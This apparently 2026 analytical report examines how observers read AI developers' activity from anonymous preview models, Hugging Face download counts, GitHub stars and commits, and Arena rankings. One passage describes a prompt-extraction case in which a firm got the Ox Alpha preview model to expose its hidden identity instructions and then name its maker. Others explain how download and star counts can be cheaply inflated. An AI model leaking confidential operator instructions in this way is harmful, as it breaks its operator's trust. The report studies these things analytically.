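*Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz* (Jungco, 2026) quotes Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, who said that a model's style of reasoning is hard to disguise and tends to reflect its training. He may well be right, but Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's AI team, had worked on R1 at DeepSeek, so even a real resemblance could have led observers to the wrong company.

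Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, found the speculation understandable but said that Hunter Alpha's architecture did not fully match DeepSeek's known models. He was right to doubt the theory, but the mismatch could not rule out V4, because the MODEL1 code had already suggested that DeepSeek's next model would have a different architecture.

Neither news report mentions comparing tokenizers, a much better test that had worked on Pony Alpha a month earlier. On 18 March Xiaomi said that Hunter Alpha was an early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro, a model meant to control AI agents. In August, *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, a newsletter issue from the education company DeepLearning.AI, still described Hunter Alpha as V4's debut and used this mistaken precedent to argue that DeepSeek might have made Ox Alpha.

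### Ox Alpha

Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and on OpenCode, another platform for developers, on 20 August. It was free for a week and could handle images and video as well as text. By then people had better ways to identify who made a model, but they still disagreed about this one. On 25 August, Euronews' *Ox Alpha* (2026) reported that no company had admitted making it.

The best evidence suggested that Z.ai made Ox Alpha. Tabbit recounts a review by Jonathan Turner, who collected other people's measurements without rerunning them. Ox Alpha's token counts matched those of GLM-5.3 on all 50 test strings. Four video clips used the same number of tokens as with GLM-5V-Turbo, and some error messages matched those of a GLM-5.3 server byte for byte. Tabbit rightly notes that none of this is proof, since developers can share a tokenizer or reuse a video component, and Z.ai's servers could host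 someone else's model. But the matches involved separate parts of the system, and a different maker would have had to copy or borrow all of those parts.

The newsletter also cited Z.ai's habit of testing models under "Alpha" code names, but this provided almost no evidence because OpenAI, xAI and Xiaomi had all tested models on OpenRouter under names ending in "Alpha".

After someone reported that Ox Alpha used cl100k_base, a tokenizer published by OpenAI, speculation wrongly shifted to MAI 2, a forthcoming model from Microsoft. The finding was compatible with a GLM model, because Z.ai had built GLM-4's tokenizer by combining the tokens of cl100k_base with Chinese and multilingual tokens of its own. The two tokenizers would therefore split much English text in the same way. To tell them apart, an investigator needed text that they split differently, such as Chinese.

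DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* describes how a marketing firm questioned Ox Alpha. When the firm asked how many words were in the previous message, the model copied out its hidden instructions in its visible reasoning to count the words. The instructions told it to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation. The firm then pasted them back in as an ordinary message, and the model replied that it was GLM, made by Z.ai.

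A model's account of its own origin is poor evidence in general, because it may have learned the answer from another model's output. DEJAN therefore also compared the model's writing with that of known models, using a measure called normalised compression distance. If C(x) is the length of text x after compression, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance is

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

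A compression program saves space by storing repeated phrases only once. If two texts share many phrases, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing the longer one alone, and the distance between them is close to zero; it is close to one if they have nothing in common. DEJAN assigned Ox Alpha to the model whose samples were closest, which was again GLM. The method can only choose among the models in the comparison, and it would misidentify a model trained to imitate another's writing.

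*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) proposes a more economical fingerprint, based on how often a model gives each possible answer when limited to one token of output. Bruckner developed it for customers who want to know whether a reseller is running the model it advertises. It is less useful for an unreleased model, because an investigator has no earlier sample of that model for comparison and can at best look for a related model.

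Z.ai ended the argument over Ox Alpha on 26 August, when its post *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* stated that it had previewed the model under that name, running entirely on Chinese chips. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) added that Z.ai did not say which chips. Z.ai also released the weights on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026), so outsiders could compare the released model's answers with those they had saved from the preview.

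The investigators who named Z.ai identified the right company, but not necessarily the right kind of model. Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, which is smaller and cheaper than GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters against 743 billion. The newsletter had suggested an upgraded version of GLM-5.3, mainly because Ox Alpha could process images and video.

Its architecture would not have reliably identified its maker even if people had seen it. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka identifies an attention method in the style of Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot, along with DeepSeek's latent attention, sparse attention and mHC. Chinese developers publish their methods and borrow each other's, so an analyst learns little about who built an unknown model by recognising a DeepSeek technique in it.

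### What such signs predict and how a developer could plant them

MODEL1 came to light in DeepSeek's code about three months before V4, early enough to help a planner, and the code was detailed enough to support correct inferences about attention. The anonymous models gave only five to seven days' notice, but people could test them. Ox Alpha scored 87.5% on a benchmark called Kingbench, just behind GLM-5.3's 91.25%, before its developer was officially confirmed. A score like this is much better evidence of strength than anything in a repository, though it applies to the preview build, which the developer may change before release.

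All four signs came before a real release, but that is partly why people remember them. To estimate how often an unknown name in a repository leads to a model, someone would have to record such names as they appear.

A developer could plant some of these signs with almost no effort. A model's description of itself is the easiest to fake because it can depend on a line of hidden instructions, as it did with Ox Alpha. A name in a repository is nearly as easy. While Ox Alpha's maker was still unknown, someone created a Hugging Face page called *Ox Alpha* that contained no weights. The page was clearly labeled as an unofficial placeholder, but passing it off as official would have taken no more effort. A false name in DeepSeek's own repository would be more convincing because outsiders can't post there without the company's approval.

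Token counts can mislead because the model's provider can supply them. It could run a rival's tokenizer on each message and report that count instead of the true one. Paying customers might notice incorrect bills, but anonymous previews are usually free.

Working code is harder to fake because engineers can run a kernel and see whether it does what it appears to do. A convincing decoy for MODEL1 would have taken skilled people considerable time. Good answers to new questions are even harder to fake, although a developer could secretly pass the questions to someone else's stronger model.

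DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai withheld their names from the previews, but there is no evidence that they planted any of these signs. They would have had reasons to, however. Xiaomi's model got a week of worldwide attention because people thought it was DeepSeek's. Z.ai's Hong Kong-listed shares rose 34% on the day it released GLM-5, so a believable rumour about its next model could be worth a lot of money.

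## Qwen and the counting of Hugging Face downloads

Once a developer has released a model's weights, analysts can track how often people download them. Qwen, Alibaba's family of more than 460 open-weight models with about half a billion to several hundred billion parameters, has the most downloads. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, called such figures one measure of influence in the AI race between the United States and China.

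Published estimates of China's share of Hugging Face downloads range from 17% to about 56% for overlapping periods. Most of the difference comes from how Hugging Face defines a download and what analysts exclude before adding up the total.

### How Hugging Face counts

A model's repository can hold dozens of files, because developers split large weights into pieces and often publish several formats. Counting every file would turn one person's download into dozens. The company avoids this in three steps, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*:

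1. For each model, Hugging Face selects certain "query files". The default is config.json, a short text file with the model's basic settings, though the makers of a software library can choose other files for models that run on it.
2. When a person or program requests a file, Hugging Face's server checks whether it is a query file.
3. If it is, the server adds one to the download count. Requests for other files add nothing.

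The server counts both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only details about it, such as its size. A program that has already saved a model may send a HEAD request to check for a newer version, and this counts as a download. Fetching config.json alone also counts. Under the default rule, anyone can therefore add one to a model's count by fetching a few kilobytes, even for a model as large as R1, whose weights take up about 670 gigabytes.

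The rules differ for GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. A GGUF file contains everything a model needs, so Hugging Face counts each one downloaded. Copying a whole repository with eight GGUF versions of a model adds eight downloads. The system can also miss real downloads. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer complained that Hugging Face counted requests for an unrelated dummy config.yaml file but not users' downloads of the model.

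Hugging Face counts all of a user's requests to a dataset within five minutes as one download, identifying the user by IP address, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. It describes no such rule for the public model counts, so a script that requested a model's config.json once a second would add 86,400 downloads a day, unless Hugging Face noticed and blocked it.

Even the all-time total can fall. A programmer who recorded the counts daily reported examples in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). Between 8 and 13 June, Qwen3.5-4B's total dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 10%. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue but did not give the cause. Anyone who estimates new downloads by subtracting one total from the next, as Lambert and Brand do, would undercount them in any period that includes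 such a drop.

### What raises the count and what escapes it

Automated testing inflates the download count, especially for small models. Programmers who maintain shared software set up tests that run whenever someone changes the code, and some of these tests download a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, whose tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Lambert and Brand add that programmers may use one small model with an unusual architecture to test support for every model that shares it.

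Other automatic downloads reflect real use. One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model that converts text into numbers so that software can search the text by meaning. TheCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports that it had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, or more than seven million a day. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) lists 5,156 likes for it. Many companies probably rely on the model, but the download count doesn't show how many, because one company with a thousand servers that each download it every morning would add as many downloads as a thousand companies with one such server each.

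AI coding agents add to the traffic. By early July 2026 they had made tens of millions of requests through Hugging Face's own software, and Hugging Face publishes each agent's share. In May, the command-line version of the Cursor coding tool had 7.0% of the users but made 15.4% of these requests, while another agent, Antigravity, had 6.8% of the users and made 1.7% of the requests. A few people running heavy automated jobs can therefore make more requests than many light users combined. Agents can't yet explain much of Qwen's total, because tens of millions of requests is small compared with billions of downloads and many of the requests are searches or uploads, though the data leave out agents that contact the site directly.

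People can also inflate the count on purpose by downloading a model repeatedly, as Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) mention in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*. This would cost almost nothing and, unlike starring a project on GitHub, would not require an account. None of these analyses accuses Alibaba of doing it.

Hugging Face's download count misses much of the use of models. A company that saves a model on its own machines may add a single download, however many customers it serves. Cloud providers also keep copies. ModelScope, Alibaba's hub, counts downloads separately, so Hugging Face's numbers probably miss much of the use of Chinese models inside China. People who use a model through an app or a paid online service don't download it at all.

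These errors don't cancel out. Automated tests tend to use small models because they load quickly, while uncounted uses often involve large models, which most people can run only on someone else's servers.

### Why the figures for China and the United States differ

*Economies of Open Intelligence* attributed 17.1% of recent downloads to Chinese developers and 15.8% to American ones. The gap is much wider on the study's public dashboard, from which The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* took shares of 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. Hugging Face's spring 2026 review put China's share at 41%, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* adds an American share of 36.5%. Lambert and Brand's ATOM report gives totals instead of shares.

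| Source | China | United States | Period | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | 17.1% | 15.8% | August 2024 to August 2025 | New models of all kinds, without same-day repeats |
| The study's dashboard | 44.2% | 27.9% | 2025 | Models in their first year, with repeats |
| Hugging Face | 41% | 36.5% | February 2025 to February 2026 | Downloads on Hugging Face |
| Lambert and Brand | 1.15 billion | 723 million | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models |

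The researchers included only models less than a year old in both figures because outdated software keeps loading old ones, so the age of the models does not explain the gap between 17.1% and 44.2%.

The internal data and the dashboard differ mainly in how they count repeat downloads. Hugging Face gave the researchers internal data that counted at most one download per user, per model, per day. The dashboard uses the public counts, which include every repeat. If 2.7 billion Chinese downloads were 44.2% of the dashboard's total, it counted about 6.1 billion downloads of new models in 2025 alone. The internal data contain only 2.2 billion downloads, for models of all ages, over more than five years.

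Removing repeat downloads also changes which Chinese company leads. In the internal data, which exclude repeats, DeepSeek's account had 9.6% of the downloads of new models and Qwen's had 4.6%. DeepSeek-R1 was the most downloaded new model. Lambert and Brand's counts, which include repeats, show 325 million downloads for Qwen by September 2025 and only 128 million for DeepSeek by January 2026. Their counts cover a different set of models, but such a large reversal suggests that a limited number of users, or their machines, downloaded Qwen's models repeatedly.

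The 17.1% probably understates how much people used Chinese models. The researchers assigned no country to unaffiliated users and international online groups, which had 57.6% of the downloads in the internal data. Many of them repackage other developers' models. An account run by the community around LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, had 16.4% by itself. When someone downloads that account's copy of a Qwen model, the download doesn't count towards China's share. The same applies to American models, so this doesn't show which country the ranking favours.

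Timing accounts for some of the gap, because the dashboard's figures run later into 2025, when Chinese models were gaining ground. Hugging Face's 41% is harder to explain because the company did not say whether it had removed repeats or old models. Many old models are American, so keeping them could explain the high American share.

Lambert and Brand get a larger Chinese share, about 56% of 2.04 billion downloads, partly because they leave out image generators and search models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They also tried to remove suspicious spikes. Their filter uses the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of a model's daily downloads, and allows 2.5 times that distance. Suppose the middle half of a model's days fall between 10,000 and 14,000 downloads. The range is 4,000, so in the usual form of this rule the upper limit is

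14,000 + (2.5 × 4,000) = 24,000 downloads a day

A test that added 5,000 downloads every day would raise the normal level without creating a spike, so it would not stand out the way a script that added a million in one weekend would.

The filter also covers only the data up to July 2025. From August, Lambert and Brand added unfiltered downloads to the filtered total. China overtook the United States in late July, and about 405 million of its lead of 428 million downloads built up in the unfiltered months. The change of method may have exaggerated China's growth, but it can't have created the lead, because the recent American numbers are unfiltered too. In February 2026 Qwen alone had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice as many as the next eight developers combined.

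Alibaba's Qwen had 942 million of China's 1.15 billion downloads in these totals, or 82%. An analyst can therefore learn little from the national figure about the dozen other Chinese developers they might want to follow.

### Alibaba's 3 billion

Alibaba made its announcement when Hugging Face published its summer report on 14 August 2026. The report credited Qwen with about 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a reprint of a China Daily article, explains that the 2.045 billion covers only Hugging Face in 2026, while the 3 billion is a cumulative total for all platforms, including ModelScope.

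Other reports disagree about the period. Rai wrote that Qwen had gained the 3 billion downloads in the previous six months. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, gave the same period and attributed the figure to Hugging Face. DoNews' *千问模型全球下载量破20亿次登顶第一* (2026), an AI-written news flash, put the six-month total at 2 billion.

The cumulative reading fits the other evidence best. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million Qwen downloads by the start of March 2026. Subtracting February's 153.6 million and a similar or smaller number for January leaves between 600 and 700 million at the end of 2025. Adding the 2.045 billion brings the total to about 2.7 billion, so ModelScope, other platforms and the Qwen models that Lambert and Brand do not track would need to account for only about 300 million more.

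If Qwen really gained 3 billion downloads in six months, about a billion or more of them must have come from outside Hugging Face. This is possible, but none of the reports gives evidence for it, and the count for ModelScope would come from Alibaba itself.

Rai's comparison of Qwen's 3 billion downloads with Google's 418 million is misleading, whatever the period, because only Qwen's number includes platforms other than Hugging Face. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen still had about five times as many downloads as Google and nine times as many as Meta, though all three numbers may include a lot of automated traffic.

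### Derivatives and the spam of June 2024

Alibaba also said that other developers had made more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen. In its summer report, Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site, compared with 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. The count also depends on how a derivative is defined. In March, Hugging Face had counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. According to the summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, the number of Qwen derivatives grew by roughly 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of 2026, which suggests steady use rather than a rush after each release.

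Derivatives seem to be better evidence of adoption than downloads because someone has to make them, though some take little work. Converting a model to GGUF, for example, is easy and involves no further training. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face found 28,531 such conversions of Qwen models, and that Qwen had published only 54 of them. Lambert and Brand exclude these conversions. They identify other derivatives by a tag in which the uploader names the original model, and they count only those with more than five downloads.

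Lambert and Brand attribute an outlier in the derivative data for June 2024 mostly to spam that had passed this threshold. Passing it takes only six requests for the right file.

They also name June 2024 as the month when Qwen first became the leading base for new derivatives. The spam makes this date doubtful, especially as Meta's share peaked at 44% two months later. But the evidence for Qwen's later rise doesn't depend on that date. By February 2026, Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives and Chinese models as a whole for 70%, leaving about 1% for all other Chinese developers combined.

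### The Relative Adoption Metric

Small models usually get far more downloads than large ones, because more computers can run them and more tests use them. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many as one with 400 billion. Their Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, therefore compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

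RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D(m, t) is the number of downloads model m has t days after its release. C₁₀(b, t) is the number the tenth-ranked model in size class b had at the same age. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of that tenth-ranked model. Lambert and Brand use tenth place rather than an average because one very popular model can pull an average far above what is typical.

Take Qwen3.5-4B, which Alibaba released in February 2026. In its class, models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, the cutoff after 30 days was 500,000 downloads. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million:

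2,400,000 / 500,000 = 4.8

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had only slightly more downloads after 30 days, 2.7 million, but scored 13.1 because people download models of its size much less often. DeepSeek V3.2 had 114,000 downloads and scored 0.5.

RAM corrects for model size but not for artificial downloads, which can push large models up the ranking most easily. In the class above 250 billion parameters, V3.2's score implies a 30-day cutoff of about 220,000 downloads. A script that sent one request every 12 seconds could reach that number in a month, even if nobody used the model.

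An early score can also be a poor predictor of later demand. V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, well below its cutoff. By 23 May 2026, about 12 weeks later, Lambert and Brand listed it at 16 million, the fourth-highest total in its class. They do not explain the jump, and the public count can't show whether it came from new users or a few automated systems.

### Do downloads track capability?

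Download counts would be a poor guide to capability even if every download came from a different person. Among Hugging Face repositories that state a parameter count, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads, while models with more than 100 billion have about 1%. The strongest open models, such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, have more than 100 billion. Part of the difference arises because developers release many more small models. After adjusting for this with Lambert and Brand's data, Hugging Face found that the typical top-ten model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the typical top-ten model with more than 100 billion.

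Qwen benefits more than any other developer from the demand for small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, had 32.9 million downloads. All the models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI had 32.8 million combined. Downloads are therefore a poor measure of capability, since those six developers' releases include models with a trillion parameters.

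Download counts are just as misleading for comparing Chinese developers. According to theCUBE Research, Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot in the first seven months of 2026, although Moonshot was well known for frontier-scale models. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Interconnects, the newsletter that publishes Lambert and Brand's work, describes the adoption of Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax as quite limited. Those developers publish almost no small models, so their low counts mainly reflect that choice.

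Download counts can greatly understate the use of a popular large model. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, in December 2025. By January it accounted for 27.2% of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers used with the ten most popular open models, but it barely appeared in the download figures. Customers could use the model through OpenRouter without downloading it.

OpenRouter's figures also have gaps. *Economies of Open Intelligence* warns that the site has a limited range of users and favours models that people can't get through other online services. Lambert and Brand received data only for each month's top ten models, so their figure of zero for Meta's share by August 2025 means only that no Llama model made the list. A model may also be popular because it is cheap rather than because it is especially good.

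Likes are a slightly better guide than downloads to which models are strongest, because people tend to give them to major new releases. Only one model appeared in both the top 25 by likes and the top 25 by downloads in 2026. But liking a model takes no effort, and likes reflect attention, which a famous company can attract with a mediocre model.

Lambert and Brand accept that download counts are imperfect, but reply that all the available usage data correlate strongly with them and show the same trends. This is a good answer to the claim that China's lead is just an effect of automated downloads. Chinese models' share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months, and test software fetching small files from Hugging Face can't have caused that. Downloads and other usage data agree better for countries than for individual models, as MiMo-V2-Flash shows.

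The reply concerns only adoption, though, because downloads, derivatives and OpenRouter tokens all measure what people use. Their agreement makes it more likely that developers really were turning to Chinese models, but none of the three measures how good those models were. Lambert and Brand had to use Arena and Artificial Analysis to assess quality.

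## Bought stars and inflated activity on GitHub

GitHub doesn't readily show how many people visit or use a project, so programmers check star counts when choosing software, and some investors check them when judging start-ups. Giving a star requires an account, but sellers who control many accounts offer stars for as little as ten cents each.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists seven such sellers, found through a Google search. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $1.62 per star, so 5,000 stars would cost $500 at the lowest price. Most sellers required a minimum order of 50 or 100 stars, and several promised delivery within hours. Some GitHub users also trade stars with each other, and some projects offer gifts for them. GitHub's rules forbid selling, buying or trading stars and offering gifts for them.

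### How StarScout detects suspected fake stars

To find out how common fake stars were, He and colleagues built a tool called StarScout and ran it on GHArchive, a public log of GitHub events. Between July 2019 and December 2024, users gave 326 million stars.

StarScout first searches for throwaway accounts. It flags any account that has starred only one repository and taken at most one other action, in the same repository on the same day. Some of these accounts belong to real people who tried GitHub once and left, so StarScout ignores them unless the repository has at least 50 suspected stars, a common minimum order for bought stars.

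Sellers who reuse their accounts leave a different pattern. To deliver on time, they make many accounts star one customer's repository within a short period, then do the same for the next customer. StarScout searches for groups of at least n accounts and m repositories in which every repository received stars from at least a fraction ρ of n accounts within a period Δt. He and colleagues set n = 50, m = 10, ρ = 0.5 and Δt = 30 days, so each repository needed at least

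0.5 × 50 = 25 stars

from the group within some 30-day period. Checking every possible group would take far too much computing, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook had used against fake likes. CopyCatch starts from a few repositories and builds groups around them, which is fast but can miss some.

The two searches found 6.0 million suspected stars in 26,254 repositories, 4.93 million of them through the group pattern. Many of these repositories had probably not bought any, because sellers' accounts also star popular projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept a repository only if it met two conditions:

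- In at least one month, it received more than 50 suspected stars, and these were more than half of that month's stars.
- Suspected stars were more than 10% of all the stars it had ever received.

Filtering left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. The six million in the paper's title is the count before filtering, so 3.81 million is the better estimate of how many stars came from deliberate campaigns.

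Fake-star campaigns became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, the detection tool StarScout detected them in 3,499 repositories, one in six of those that received at least 50 stars that month. Fake stars still made up no more than about 1% of all stars in any month, since the average campaign had only about 200.

### How reliable the detection is

Hao He and colleagues tested StarScout on a known malware network of 847 repositories, whose stars came from 15,672 suspicious accounts. The tool detected 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts.

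False alarms are harder to measure because outsiders can't tell whether a star is sincere. As an indirect check, He and colleagues looked at disappearances from GitHub and found that 90% of the detected repositories were gone by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%.

Both tests mainly show that StarScout is good at finding malware. GitHub has other reasons to delete malware, so the high deletion rate is weak evidence that StarScout is right about an AI start-up whose repository is still online.

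Hao He and colleagues acknowledge that StarScout detects only suspected fake stars. They consider its evidence too weak to justify punishing anyone, which would usually require private information such as IP addresses. They chose thresholds, such as 50 stars, by judgement and couldn't test many alternatives. Even if StarScout were 99% accurate, the list would include about 180 innocent repositories, so they avoid naming any that are not obviously malicious.

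The filter can also miss large purchases by famous projects. A repository with 90,000 real stars could add 10,000 bought ones, for about $1,000 at the lowest price, without exceeding the 10% limit. StarScout is therefore much more likely to catch an unknown project buying its first few hundred stars than a well-known laboratory adding to a high count.

### Who buys stars

Most of the campaigns probably promoted malware. He and colleagues could not read the deleted repositories, which were 90% of the total, but many had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Similar repositories that were still online contained malware, so He and colleagues inferred that most of the deleted ones had too.

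They then sorted about 580 of the 1,783 surviving repositories by reading their descriptions. Spam and malware made up 22.6%, and AI projects came second with 16.6%. These shares are slightly skewed because He and colleagues deliberately included every repository that had reached GitHub's Trending page or was linked to a published software package. In a random sample of the rest, the shares were 31.1% and 15.1%. Applied to all the surviving repositories, the two AI shares give roughly 270 to 300 AI projects, less than 2% of all the repositories with campaigns. Many of these AI projects held the code for academic papers or start-ups' products.

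AI projects were more prominent on the Trending page, where people look for promising new software. Only 78 repositories with campaigns reached the page, and 25 of them were AI projects.

He and colleagues report no evidence that a state-backed group or a frontier AI laboratory bought stars, but this is only mildly reassuring because they did not try to identify the buyers. The closest case they mention is OceanBase, a database project linked to Alibaba, which offered gifts for stars. Its chief technology officer apologised in 2021 after the offer caused controversy.

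Fake stars on a laboratory's repository do not prove that the laboratory bought them, since anyone can buy stars for someone else's project. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, bought stars for other people's projects to test whether stars attract users.

### Do bought stars attract real users?

Shen and colleagues randomly chose 100 of 622 newly listed Python packages and had acquaintances star them. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of those packages. Starting from about zero, the typical package gained 69 stars in the group of 25 and 20 stars in the group of 75. Over the next five months, neither group's downloads differed detectably from those of the remaining 522 packages. They caution that the experiment could have missed small effects and that a larger purchase might work better.

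He and colleagues used a statistical model of how repositories gain stars from month to month, and found that fake stars had a small promotional effect lasting less than two months. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. The same increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month. After the first two months, a history of buying stars was associated with slightly fewer real ones. The purchases may not be the cause, because an inexperienced developer might both buy stars and fail to attract users.

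Fake stars could mislead an analyst for much longer than a programmer, because a programmer who tries a poor program soon stops using it, while an analyst who only reads the star count doesn't test the program.

### Commits and pull requests after coding agents

Repositories with star campaigns rarely had much other activity, particularly comments or pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of commits into a project. He et al. considered comments and pull requests much harder to fake than stars. That was a good reason to prefer them as indicators in 2024, but AI coding agents, which can write and submit code with little supervision, have since made pull requests easy to produce.

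GitHub's annual statistical report, *Octoverse* (2026), announced record numbers of commits and pushes (uploads of one or more commits). According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub counted 34.3 billion commits in the year to September 2026. AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. GitHub did not attribute the growth to any single cause, and its figures do not measure the quality of the software.

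This growth is easy to misread because GitHub also changed how it counts commits. GitHub's engineers counted 7.38 billion commits in September 2026 alone and put the growth since September 2025 at more than fivefold, or sixfold according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. This implies between 1.2 and 1.5 billion commits in September 2025, more than the nearly one billion that the 2025 edition of GitHub's *Octoverse* reported for the whole year. A direct comparison with the *Octoverse* total would therefore overstate the growth, putting it at more than thirtyfold. The *Octoverse* figure was also poorly defined, since GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* calls the same number "pushes" in its title and "commits" in its text.

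More commits need not mean much more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside a programmer, or autonomous agents that work alone. They compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. The table shows the tools' combined effect about six months after adoption.

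| Measure | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for users, rose by only 30%. These figures are not quite comparable, because the commit figure includes work by autonomous agents and the release figure has no separate estimate of their effect. Without autonomous agents, commits rose by about 140%, still more than four times as much as releases.

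Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At zero, extra code would be worthless without extra reviewers. At 0.25, it helps a little but can't make up for a shortage of reviewers. The researchers expect better AI to ease some of these bottlenecks, according to Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity*.

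Programmers may adopt new tools when they are about to start a busy project, which would exaggerate the measured effect of AI tools on commits. To check this, Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. The Docker adopters' commits settled about 23% higher, compared with 109% for adopters of interactive AI agents. Even if busy projects caused the whole Docker increase, most of the AI effect would remain.

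The gap between the software developers publish and the software people use is even wider. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents became common to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received stayed roughly flat. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

These results predate the summer of 2026, when GitHub recorded its sharpest rise in agent activity. The gap between commits and releases could be wider now because agents write more code, or narrower because they have become better at reviewing it.

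### Comparing countries and laboratories

GitHub's Innovation Graph gives quarterly statistics for each economy, including the numbers of pushes, repositories and developers. GitHub invites researchers to use them for purposes such as improving measures of economic growth. The *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* ranks the European Union, which GitHub counts as one economy, first for pushes, and India first for growth in repositories. It's FOSS reported in *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* that India had also overtaken the United States in the number of open-source contributors. These statistics cover all kinds of software, so they are a very indirect guide to a country's strength in AI.

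Activity can also change for reasons unrelated to skill. In Syria, it grew quickly from late 2025, after eased sanctions let GitHub offer more features there. Cross-border contributions rose by 9% worldwide in early 2023, and GitHub half-jokingly attributed the rise to a research lab that offered people who reported bugs a chance to win up to $500 in credits.

Coding agents make comparisons between countries harder still, because countries adopt them at different rates. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million commits and found uneven uptake. By the end of 2024, around a third of new functions (small units of code) in the United States involved AI, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. A country that adopts agents sooner will seem to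 pull ahead in commits even if it publishes little more software than before.

In the study by Demirer and colleagues, interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. If two countries adopted the same agents at the same time, commits would probably grow faster in the one with a larger share of occasional programmers.

Comparisons between laboratories have the same problem. Suppose two laboratories each make 1,000 commits and publish ten releases a year, and one of them then adopts AI tools with the average effects in the table. It would make 2,800 commits and publish 13 releases a year. An analyst counting commits would think it was almost three times as productive as its rival, when it was publishing only 30% more releases.

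A laboratory can also keep most of its work in private repositories, where outsiders can't count it. Releases are a better measure of output than commits, but a developer can split one release into several, and the number of releases doesn't measure their quality. Reading the code is usually more informative than counting changes to it. DeepSeek's FlashMLA update revealed part of an unreleased model's design, but it would add no more to a commit count than a corrected spelling mistake.

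## Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena ranking

Stars, downloads and commits don't measure the quality of a model's answers, whereas Arena's scores come from people comparing those answers. In April 2025 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that investors were using these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment (Willison 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). That same month, Meta advertised a high Arena rank earned by a different model from the one it released.

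### From votes to scores

Arena's users write their own questions, read two anonymous answers, and pick one or declare a tie. Arena then reveals which models wrote the answers.

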